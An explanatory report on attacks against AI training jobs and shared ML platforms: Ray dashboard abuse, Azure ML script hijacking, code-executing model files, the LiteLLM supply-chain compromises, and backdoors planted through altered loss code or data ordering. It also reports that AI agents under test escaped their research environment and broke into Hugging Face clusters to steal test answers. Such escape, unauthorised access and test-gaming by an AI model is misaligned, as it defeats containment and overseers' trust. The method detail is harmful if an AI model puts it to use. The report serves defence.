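# Attacks on AI training jobs and model architectures, and how they spread across the customers of shared platforms

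## What a training job is and which parts can be attacked

An AI model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a set of examples. A training job is one run of such a program, together with its code, settings, machines and permissions. Training needs expensive processors, which most developers rent. They either run the rented machines themselves or use a managed AI platform, a service that runs training for customers on infrastructure it controls. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell such services. Each customer, called a tenant, shares machinery with other customers and relies on the platform to keep them separate.

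An attacker who takes over a training job can read the customer's data, copy the model or change what it learns. Because customers share machinery and developers build on one another's models, the harm can also spread to people uninvolved in that job. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, lists five targets: the training pipeline, the interface through which people query the model, the links between machines, the identity layer (accounts and their permissions) and the finished model. A single job involves all five between submission and release.

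### Weights, gradients and the learning rate

A model consists of an architecture, meaning the operations it performs and how they connect, and weights, the numbers those operations use. Large language models have billions of weights. In each step of training, the program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error, and computes a gradient for every weight: how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. It then moves each weight the other way. In the simplest version of the rule,

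new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate is a setting that someone chooses before training. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and never settle. If it is too low, the model learns little in the time available.

Developers build language models in two phases. Pretraining teaches a model general patterns from an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a task with far less data. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is now the dominant cheap method of fine-tuning, according to Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*. It leaves the pretrained weights frozen and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Where a layer of the original model turns an input X into XW, the adapted layer produces

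Y = XW + XAB,

and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical inner dimension of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many.

A training job's settings strongly affect its result. Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned two models on school mathematics problems under many combinations of learning rate, batch size and adapter size. The best combinations gave 42.8% correct answers with one model and 73.9% with the other. The median combinations gave 4% and 31%, and the worst often gave no correct answers. So an attacker can ruin the result just by editing a few numbers in the job's configuration. This would probably look like an honest mistake, since honest teams often pick bad settings.

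### One job, from submission to release

Suppose an insurance company wants to fine-tune an openly available language model on its past letters to policyholders. Its engineers write the training code and pack it into a container image, a bundle of the program and every library it needs, which runs the same way on any machine. Google Cloud's *Create a serverless training job* describes a single command that builds the image from code on the engineer's own computer, uploads it to a registry (a store of images) and starts the job. The request to start a job also includes its configuration. AWS's *create-training-job*, the reference page for starting a job on Amazon's SageMaker platform, lists the image, up to 100 settings (such as the learning rate), the location of the data, the type and number of machines, where to save checkpoints and the finished model, and a role, which is the identity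 the job will act under.

The insurer controls all of this, and the platform accepts the request from anyone who presents valid credentials with the right permissions. An attacker who steals an engineer's credentials therefore doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the online security course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, describes permission to create a training job as, in effect, permission to run any code on the provider's machines. That code also gets the role's permissions, which may well exceed the engineer's own. AWS requires a separate permission to pass a role to a job, which reduces the number of people whose credentials would be useful for this attack.

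The request goes to the control plane, the systems through which the platform creates, configures and oversees customers' resources. Software called an orchestrator then places the job on machines with room for it. The platform company runs both. The job also receives a service account, a software identity whose permissions the running code can use. On Google's platform, training code runs by default under an account that Google creates and manages. Google Cloud lets customers substitute an account with fewer permissions, and gives as one reason that its default service agent can reach BigQuery and Cloud Storage, where customers keep their databases and files. If the insurer leaves a broad default in place, an intruder in the job may reach much more than the letters. An intruder in the control plane would have a far larger blast radius, the set of systems and customers that one compromise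 can reach, because the control plane configures every customer's jobs.

Next the container starts on its machines. Containers on one host share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container and get into others. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a program inside it has another layer of software to defeat before it reaches other tenants. Either can serve as the isolation boundary, the mechanism meant to stop one tenant from reading or changing what belongs to another. The insurer cannot easily check which one protects it, or how well. Attacking Cloud Service Providers describes the customer's code as running in a part of the cloud that the provider owns and the customer cannot see.

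The container then loads the base model and the data, which gives outsiders their best chance to attack. Several common file formats for models can carry program code that runs when the job opens the file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) considers malicious files that act at loading, during training or later, when people use the model. Choosing a reputable publisher gives only limited protection, because attackers can hijack a respected maintainer's credentials. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counts this as a threat alongside developers who upload harmful models on purpose. *Sentry* (2025) names three places where an attacker could swap a clean model or dataset before it reaches the processors' memory: in transit, in the user's own storage, and at the hub that distributes it.

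Data can be as dangerous as models. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing machine at Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. The intruders then took over the underlying machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published the disclosure, the company did not know who the intruders were. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that they were AI agents it had been testing. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) sets out the timeline.

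A training job on several processors usually gives each one a copy of the model and a share of the data. After every step, the processors average their gradients to keep the copies identical. Each processor accepts the others' gradients, and plain averaging doesn't limit any one contribution, so an attacker who controls one machine can send values large enough to move the shared weights where they want. AWS can encrypt traffic between the machines, but warns that this might make training take longer. It can also block all of the container's network access except to other machines in the same job. This stops a malicious program from sending the insurer's letters directly to an outside machine, but the program can still alter the model that the platform collects at the end.

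The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state, to the insurer's storage. Checkpoints matter most to customers who accept possible interruptions in return for AWS's discount of up to 80%, because an interrupted job can resume from the last checkpoint. The resumed job will read whatever file is at the agreed path, so someone with write access to that folder could replace the checkpoint during a pause without touching the job. Storage also attracts intruders who want to outlast the job. AWS's *SageMaker AI Training Jobs* explains that the platform releases the machines when a job ends, so such intruders have to leave something behind in storage, the image registry or the model.

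Finally, the insurer deploys the model, and policyholders start asking it questions. Google runs deployed models under a different account from training jobs, and Google Cloud advises customers to rely on that account only for reading the model's files. Code hidden in a tampered model could therefore steal less there than during training, unless the insurer has attached an account with broader access. But deployment assumes that the file in the output folder is the one the job produced, so anyone who can write to that folder can replace the model that policyholders use. A signed record of each job would help, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that issues one. It also acknowledges that a program that escapes its container could still interfere with the training, and that someone who stole the signing keys could undermine the records.

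### Four things an attacker may want

An attacker needs only read access to steal data or weights. The job carries on as before, so the victim may never notice. Stealing computing power means running a program on someone else's processors, for example to mine cryptocurrency or serve models to paying users. The victim can usually see this theft on the bill, though perhaps weeks later.

To spoil a training run, an attacker must be able to change a setting, some of the data, or the gradients. A crude attack shows up in the first test of the finished model, but a mild one that lowers accuracy by a few points is harder to tell from bad luck, and it wastes the victim's time and machine hours.

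Planting a backdoor is the most delicate of the four. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The insurer's model might assess claims correctly for years but approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. Ordinary accuracy tests will not find the backdoor, because they do not contain the phrase. The attacker can put the behaviour into the weights through the training data or, with access to the model definition, build it into the architecture.

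Attackers with different aims often need the same access. By OpenAI's account, which Nanos and colleagues quote, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to steal data, namely the solutions to a test they had been set. To do this they gained administrator rights over several clusters, which could have served the other aims too. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, probably more because the intruders were after something else than because tampering would have been hard.

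### How one compromise reaches many customers

An attacker's most obvious route is across the isolation boundary between one tenant's job and another's. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. On some they broke out of containers and virtual machines on shared servers, and on some they could read other tenants' data. In one case they ran code across the boundary between two accounts, both of which they owned. They used only faulty configurations and publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

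Training jobs can share a copy of the base model as well as a machine. ALTO trains many adapters at once on the same processors, around one frozen copy of the base model. *LobRA* (Lin, Wang and Fu, 2025) proposes this kind of joint training as a way for service providers to cut costs. Both are research systems. If a platform used such a design for several customers, their adapters would no longer sit in separate containers, so the training software itself would have to keep the customers apart.

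A second route is to break into the platform itself, which does not require a neighbouring customer. Platforms hold passwords, access keys and datasets for their customers, so one break-in gives the attacker material from many of them, and the keys may also open the customers' other systems. For example, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 intruders reached the model-hosting company Fireworks through one of its cloud suppliers. That month's breaches exposed chat transcripts from the note-taking service Notion, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

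An attacker can also tamper with a model and wait for others to build on it. The victims download the model themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and stronger isolation between tenants doesn't help. Fine-tuning may not remove a hidden behaviour, because in the LoRA formula the new training leaves the term XW as the attacker made it and only adds XAB.

### The chain of firms, and two kinds of training

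The insurer's model depends on a chain of suppliers. Nvidia and other makers supply the processors and their drivers, and open-source projects supply software such as PyTorch, for building models, and Kubernetes, for running containers. Cloud providers buy the processors and rent them out. Some, like Amazon, run general-purpose clouds, and others are neoclouds. *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* (Attwood, 2025) defines neoclouds as companies that rent out AI processors without offering traditional cloud services. Managed platforms run on their own machines or on rented ones. Customers such as the insurer come next, followed by their own users. A flaw near the top of the chain can reach everyone below, and those at the bottom may not know who the firms above them are.

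The largest AI developers also rent, and Nanos and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the neoclouds' clients. But a frontier laboratory pretraining a model buys a very different service from the insurer's. AWS's *Train a Model with Amazon SageMaker* distinguishes ordinary training jobs from HyperPod, which provides persistent clusters with thousands of processors for building large models. The newsletter essay *Neoclouds* describes multi-year contracts that reserve a whole site for one tenant, the largest covering roughly 100,000 processors. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier laboratories generally rent bare machines, install their own software and give the neocloud's staff read-only access.

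With no other tenants on the machines, the route across an isolation boundary is largely closed. Attackers can still get in through suppliers, stolen credentials or the laboratory's own software. In an unusual example of the last, OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet from its research environment in May 2026, two months before they reached Hugging Face, by attacking an internal server for software packages. No neighbouring customer was involved. A persistent cluster also gives an intruder months to work in, while an ordinary fine-tuning job may last a day, and a backdoor planted in pretraining would reach everyone who later builds on the model. The insurer's job is a less valuable target but easier to reach, since it runs on machines shared with other customers, often under default permissions, and builds on a model that someone else trained.

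## How attackers take control of training jobs

To control a training job, an attacker must run their own code with the job's permissions. They can submit a job themselves, edit the code of a job someone else has scheduled, or hide code in a model file or software package that the job will load. None of these methods requires escaping a container or sharing a machine with the victim. In several of the cases below, the software worked as designed.

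### Submitting a job to an open cluster

Ray is open-source software that spreads Python programs over many machines. Developers use it to prepare data, train models and serve them. To start a job, a user sends a request to the cluster's dashboard, a web server that also takes instructions from other programs. The request includes a command, which Ray then runs on the cluster. In 2023, the dashboard did not check who had sent the request unless it was configured to do so.

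The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported this to Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, in August 2023. Anyone who could connect to the dashboard over a network could run a command that read the cluster's data and code and spread to all its machines. The attacker could also reach beyond the cluster, because Ray's machines on AWS had full permissions over Amazon's machine rental and file storage by default. Bishop Fox used a related flaw, which Anyscale later fixed, to take the credentials for these permissions from a test installation. The testers then used the credentials to reconfigure an existing machine so that they gained control of it when it started. If the insurer had fine-tuned its model on such a cluster, an intruder could have used one open dashboard to reach every file in its Amazon account.

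The missing check was listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray's purpose is to run whatever code its users send. On this view, the operator has already allowed anyone who can reach the dashboard to run code, and has to keep everyone else off the network. Anyscale also feared that users would rely on a login check inside Ray and neglect the security of the network around it. But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a later release.

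Anyscale's argument holds for operators who read the documentation and set up their network correctly, but a login check would have protected many of those who did not. The dispute also made the problem harder to manage. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still marks the entry as disputed (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, 2023), and no version of Ray counts as fixed, so a company could install every update and remain exposed. In November 2025 the security firm VulnCheck registered a new CVE because Ray still left authentication off by default. The CVE programme withdrew it within a week, saying that it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that it conflicted with the 2023 entry (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*).

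Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks using the flaw to September 2023, about two months before it became public. The security firm Oligo revealed the attacks in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on other people's clusters and stole secrets and data from running AI jobs. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024.

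These attackers first sent a small job to Ray dashboards across the internet. The job made the receiving machine contact the attackers' server, which showed them that they could run jobs on it. They then submitted larger jobs, and when one failed, they read the error messages in Ray's job history and corrected it. To spread through a cluster, they used an ordinary feature of Ray to place a job on each machine. One program counted the available processors and requested about 60% of them, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue. On other machines, attackers freed up capacity by killing the owner's jobs or rival gangs' mining programs.

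The attackers particularly wanted Nvidia's A100 processors, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour each. At that price, a machine with eight of them costs the victim about $17,000 to $23,000 a month. The attackers hid their activity from Ray's monitoring, so the dashboard showed the processors as idle. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab closed the account on 5 November, and the group was working from GitHub five days later. Lumelsky and Elbaz infer from the comments and structure of the code that a language model wrote some of it.

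Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. An exposed server is one that strangers can reach, and they describe only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised. Some of the exposed servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The figures for the first campaign are also imprecise, since the article puts both the exposed and the compromised servers in the thousands. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in a large number. The evidence establishes that attackers took over real clusters on several continents, but not how many.

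Attackers can sometimes take control of Ray even when it isn't exposed to the internet. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where the dashboard normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, including web browsers. Ray tried to block browser requests by checking the label that browsers attach to them, but a script in Firefox or Safari can change that label. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that researchers combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the developer's machine as part of the attacker's website. If a developer opened a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, the attacker could then run commands on the developer's machine without the developer clicking on anything. The commands would have the permissions of whoever had started Ray, which on a developer's laptop often means access to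 source code and cloud credentials.

This flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakens Anyscale's original argument, because the attacker gets in through a browser that is already inside the boundary. Anyscale fixed it in version 2.52.0, in November 2025. Nine months later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to act. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers could also use it against Ray installations on machines near the developer's on a network. Even after that fix, a web page could still delete jobs from some clusters until version 2.54.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), although it could not run code that way.

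Version 2.52.0 also introduced authentication, which requires every request to include a secret string called a token, but users had to turn it on. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 made it the default when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. A developer who starts a cluster by hand gets authentication only if a token already exists, and otherwise gets a warning. Version 2.61 will extend the default to all clusters, but at the end of November 2026 the newest release on the Ray download page was 2.60.1. So a cluster of several machines, which a large training job needs, can still start without authentication unless its operator sets it up.

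The new default will help most with accidental exposure. According to Ray's development documentation, a cluster will not start without a token unless the operator explicitly opts out. But everyone on a cluster shares one token that does not expire, so an attacker who steals it from any user can submit any job. Bishop Fox complained in 2023 that operators could not give one user permission to view and another permission to run jobs, and they still cannot do so with a shared token.

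### Changing what a scheduled job runs

An attacker who cannot submit jobs may still be able to write to the place where a job's code is stored. In 2025 Orca Security demonstrated this on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's managed AI platform. Customers can schedule pipelines, which are series of steps such as cleaning text and then training a model on it. For each step, the platform created a short script to start the work, saved it in the customer's storage account, and read it from there when the job ran.

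Orca's researcher created a user whose only permissions were to read and write files in that storage account. The user replaced the script for one step of a scheduled pipeline, and the platform executed the replacement at the next run. The platform wrote the output to a log in the same storage account, where the user could read it. The folder for each type of step had the same name in every workspace the researcher checked, so an attacker would know where to put the file.

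What the script could do depended on the identity of the machine that ran it. It first read a password from the digital vault attached to the project. When the researcher gave the machine an identity with rights over a second vault, outside the project, the script could open that one too. The worst result came from single sign-on, which was on by default and let code on the machine act as the person who had created the machine. In the test, this person owned the subscription, the account through which a company buys its Azure services. The script used their authority to make the low-privileged user an owner too.

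Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* is partly right that an attacker could take over the full subscription "under default configurations". Single sign-on was the default, but the takeover also required the machine's creator to be an owner. If an engineer with narrower rights had created the machine, the script would have gained only those rights. Orca tested its own account and did not describe an attack on a real customer.

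According to Orca, Microsoft replied that the platform was behaving as intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine that runs the jobs. Anyscale defended Ray in a similar way, and both companies drew the security boundary so that the attacker was already inside it. A manager who lets a contractor update files in a folder is unlikely to realise that this also lets the contractor run programs, let alone act under a colleague's identity. Orca's strongest evidence against Microsoft's view is the second vault, which lay outside the project even if the storage and the machine count as a single unit.

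Microsoft nevertheless changed the design. The platform now takes a snapshot of a step's code and runs jobs from that copy, so editing the script in storage no longer affects existing jobs. Microsoft also clarified its documentation and promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version. Orca still advises customers to restrict who can write to the storage account, because a step registered or updated later could include an altered script.

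The same disagreement arose in 2023, when Orca reported a similar route through storage permissions in Azure Functions, a service for running small programs. Microsoft Security Response Center's *Best practices regarding Azure storage keys* (2023) concluded that this was not a security issue but that customers could grant overly broad permissions, and announced improvements. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes the same pattern in notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists write and run code. An attacker with excessive permissions over the storage account could get code to run in a colleague's notebook.

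A snapshot protects only the code. The job still has to read its data, base model and checkpoints from storage, and some of those files can also run code.

### Files that execute when loaded

PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. Besides the weights, which are numbers, a checkpoint may hold the training program's settings, its progress through the data and custom objects. Pickle can store nearly all of these because it records instructions for rebuilding each object. An instruction can name a Python function and the values to pass to it, and Python calls that function while loading the file. Normally, the function might assemble a table of weights, but an attacker can name one that starts another program.

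The attacker needs to get the victim to load the file, either by publishing it or by replacing one the victim already uses. The code then runs with the permissions of the process that loads it, which in a training job are those of the service account. It runs before the training program can inspect the loaded data. The file can also contain working weights, so the job continues and the engineers see nothing unusual. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data from a source they do not trust.

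This applies to the insurer's own checkpoints as well as to the base model it downloaded. If an interrupted job resumes from a pickle file, a contractor who can write to the checkpoint folder but cannot start jobs could run code under the job's identity. Orca found the same step up in permissions in Azure, but it does not depend on any particular cloud.

Some model publishers supply program code openly. When researchers invent a new architecture, the standard libraries do not yet support it, so the researchers publish Python files that define it alongside the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download and run these files, but only if the user agrees. A user who wants the model has to agree, and the instructions for many models include the necessary setting. The publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, can also change the files later. Users can guard against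 this by fixing the exact version they download, but this protects them only if they have reviewed that version.

Configuration files can run code, even though they look safer because they usually contain plain text. Some tools let that text name a function to call. In Hydra, an open-source configuration library that began at Facebook, a researcher can switch training methods by changing a name in a file. Hydra then finds the matching Python code and runs it with the settings listed below the name, so whoever writes the file chooses what to run. In 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw in NeMo, its toolkit for speech and language models, that let a model file with malicious settings run code as it loaded. A company could create the same problem internally if it let junior staff edit job configurations on the assumption that they could only adjust learning rates.

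Hugging Face developed a file format called safetensors to avoid these problems. A safetensors file begins with a short text header that lists the name, dimensions and position in the file of each table of weights, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no place for instructions, and a program that reads it only has to copy numbers into memory. Opening the file therefore cannot run an attacker's code unless the program that reads it has a bug.

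Safetensors cannot store arbitrary Python objects, so many training programs use it for the weights in a checkpoint but save the state of the optimiser (the part of the program that updates the weights) and other settings in pickle files. A developer resuming an interrupted job may therefore open several pickle files, even if they never open one when they download a finished model in safetensors.

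PyTorch has a restricted way of loading that still reads pickle but permits only a short list of functions, mainly those needed to rebuild weights. It became the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. Older programs may switch it off, and users can add functions to the list when a file will not load. The restriction has also failed more than once, leaving people who had followed the safety advice exposed until they upgraded. In April 2025 the PyTorch project disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even in restricted mode. Another flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026 and was fixed in version 2.10.0. It let a malicious checkpoint corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code.

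Neither safetensors nor restricted loading checks how a model behaves, so a file that passes both can contain a model with a backdoor. They also don't check Python or configuration files that come with the weights. The header of a safetensors file can hold extra text, and a program that passed this text to a tool like Hydra would let an attacker run code, which the format was meant to prevent. A digital signature can confirm who published a model, but not that the model is harmless.

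### Software dependencies

The insurer's container image holds dozens of software packages. Its engineers chose only a few, and the others were installed because those few require them. An installer called pip usually fetches packages from the Python Package Index, or PyPI, a public store to which anyone can upload. A package's code runs with the permissions of the program that uses it. Attackers therefore try to get malicious code into a package that many others require.

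In December 2022 an attacker got malicious code into PyTorch installations without breaking into the project. PyTorch publishes a test version every night, which then required a package called torchtriton from the project's own package index. Nobody had registered that name on the public index, PyPI, so the attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package, which pip installed in preference to the real one. People who used pip to install the nightly version for Linux between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package. It collected information about the machine, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out inside encrypted DNS lookups. The malicious code ran only when a program loaded torchtriton, and PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The project renamed the package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

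The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in 2026 needed deeper access. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many different companies through one interface. Many training environments include it, even though it isn't training software, because other tools require it. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports over 95 million downloads a month and lists MLflow, which teams use to keep records of their training runs, among the projects that depend on it. Machines with LiteLLM installed are often valuable targets because it can also run as a gateway that holds a company's passwords for all its AI providers.

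Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build process, which turns the source code into packages, automatically installed the altered scanner. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that they were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March before PyPI blocked them. These versions could steal many secrets from any machine that installed them, including login keys and credentials for Amazon, Microsoft and Kubernetes accounts (Willison, 2026). FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware could also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

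LiteLLM responded by rebuilding its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks before publication, according to its *Security Update* (2026). On 21 October the new process still published a malicious version. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally made public a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the attacker obtained three access tokens there for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code.

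Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that stolen tokens let the attacker both submit the malicious change and approve it. This probably explains why the stronger checks failed, because requiring a second person to approve each release gives little protection when one attacker can act as both people. The official release process also signed the malicious package, according to the title of a Korean account, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), so checking the signature would only have confirmed that the package came from LiteLLM.

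The malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The security firm Wiz, which Martin cites, counted about 49,000 downloads in that time. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon credentials. The false torchtriton package was available for five days in 2022 but reached only people who used a test version of PyTorch over Christmas, while the LiteLLM releases reached the ordinary users of a very popular package.

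Download counts and exposure estimates do not measure the number of victims. Automated systems may download the same package many times a day, often onto machines that exist for only a few minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the March attack affected 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build pipelines, an average of 172 pipelines per organisation. CloudSEK cautioned that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and still need independent checking, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

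One package can reach so many training environments so quickly because nobody has to decide to install it. If a team's build instructions specify the newest version of each library, the next build installs whatever PyPI offers at that moment. If that version is malicious, every training job started from the resulting container image contains the malicious code, even after PyPI has removed the package. Teams that pin their packages, meaning they list an exact version of each, are safe from this unless they choose the bad version. In March, pinning protected people who used LiteLLM's official container image, according to a company statement repeated in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. In October, the attacker's code was also in the official images, including those labelled as the latest, for more than two and a half hours. Customers who had stayed on an earlier version were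 unaffected.

The October malware could run even in jobs that didn't use LiteLLM. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware placed files that run whenever Python starts. ("Backdoor" here means a way back into the machine, not hidden behaviour in a model.) Nearly all training programs are written in Python, so any job in an affected environment would have run the attacker's code as soon as it started. The Korean account advises victims to delete these files before installing a clean version, and to replace every secret the machine could reach.

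In all three compromises, the malware that researchers described was built to steal. Inside a training job, it could also have changed the job's data, settings and weights, because it would have had the job's access to them.

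## How a compromised job changes the model it trains

The training program contains the code that measures the model's errors, chooses which letters to train it on next, and updates its weights. An attacker who controls the program can change any of this without altering the dataset. The insurer could therefore read every letter in its training set, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model that approves fraudulent claims.

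### A second objective in the loss function

A training program reduces the model's error on a batch of examples to one number, the loss, and computes every gradient from it. An attacker who controls the loss can therefore control what the model learns. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance, perhaps for an open-source library, and never sees the victim's data, the running job or the finished model.

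The altered code first computes the ordinary loss. It then copies some examples from the batch, adds the trigger to each copy and replaces the correct answer with the attacker's. In the insurer's job, it might insert an odd phrase into a claim and change "reject" to "approve". It measures the model's error on these copies as well, and combines the two losses:

L = a1·L_main + a2·L_backdoor.

The rest of the program then adjusts the weights to reduce L, as it would in an uncompromised job. The poisoned copies exist only in memory, so the stored dataset stays clean.

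If a2 is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy drops and someone may investigate. The right values of a1 and a2 depend on data and a model that the attacker cannot see, so the code has to find them during training. It computes a separate gradient for each loss, then picks the two non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. This keeps the objective with the larger gradient from dominating. For example, if the gradients are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1, the first gets a weight of 0.1 and the second 0.9.

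Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on several tasks. The figures give accuracy without and with the attack.

| Main task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Main accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photos | One pixel | Labels the photo "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | A pattern of pixels | Multiplies the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
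| Counting faces | One pixel | Identifies four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Calls the review positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Accuracy on the main task never fell by more than half a point, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss all four backdoors. The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger to the film-review model, because any review that mentions the director activates the backdoor. A similar backdoor could make an insurer's model favour one repair firm. These models were small by current standards (the review model had 82 million weights), but the method doesn't depend on model size.

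The paper also tests one defence of each main kind. Neural Cleanse looks for a suspiciously small change that pushes any image towards one label. SentiNet checks which part of an image the model relies on. The attack evaded both by adding a third term to the loss, which trained the model to pass the check and lowered its accuracy by less than one point. The remaining defence, gradient shaping, limits the influence of rare examples. It failed because the altered code added the backdoor to every batch, so the poisoned examples were not rare. These tests do not prove that all defences would fail, although theorists have since shown that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle.

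Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the training code instead. Computing L_backdoor takes extra operations, so a program could compare the operations in each training step with a signed reference list. It would have to check every step, because the attack can work even if it affects only some steps. The check assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code, since an intruder who controls the whole job could switch the check off.

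In 2020, the tests that came with three popular PyTorch libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. According to the 2020 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, attacks on code affect the widest range of victims because many teams train with the same libraries.

### The same data in a different order

An attacker can also change the order of the examples without changing the loss. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its loss on an example x is (w − x)²/2. The gradient is w − x, so with a learning rate of 0.5 each step moves w halfway towards x. The data are two zeros and two ones.

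| Order of the data | w after each step |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 |

The same four numbers give two very different models, and neither is at 0.5, the value that fits the data best. The last example counts for half of the result, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. With a learning rate of 0.05, the two orders would end much closer together, at about 0.098 and 0.088. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) shows that order generally matters less when the learning rate is small, because it affects the result only through terms that contain the square of the learning rate or a higher power. Uncompromised training programs shuffle the data, so no group of examples regularly comes last.

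In the main experiments, the attacker could not see the model, so it trained a small substitute on the same batches and used it to rank examples from easy to hard. The researchers then fed the examples to the real model in various sorted orders. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, the model reached 90.5% accuracy without an attack. Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy by 11 or 12 points. Sorting the individual photos, which changed the contents of each batch, lowered the best accuracy to between 26% and 31%. The model reached that peak during the first pass through the data, when the attacker was only observing and had not yet reordered anything. After that, the model did little better than guessing.

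The weaker attack, rearranging batches, depends on how the victim's program forms them. When the program drew new batches for every pass, rearranging them lowered accuracy on the same photos by less than 2 points, while sorting individual photos still lowered it by 55 points or more. On news articles, rearranging batches had almost no effect, while sorting the articles lowered accuracy by between 2 and 34 points. These results may not apply to large language models, because developers usually pretrain them in roughly one pass, which would leave the attacker no earlier pass in which to rank the data.

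A short attack can do lasting damage. The researchers attacked one job only during its tenth pass through the training data, using batches that each contained only one class of photo. The model had not fully recovered more than 90 passes later.

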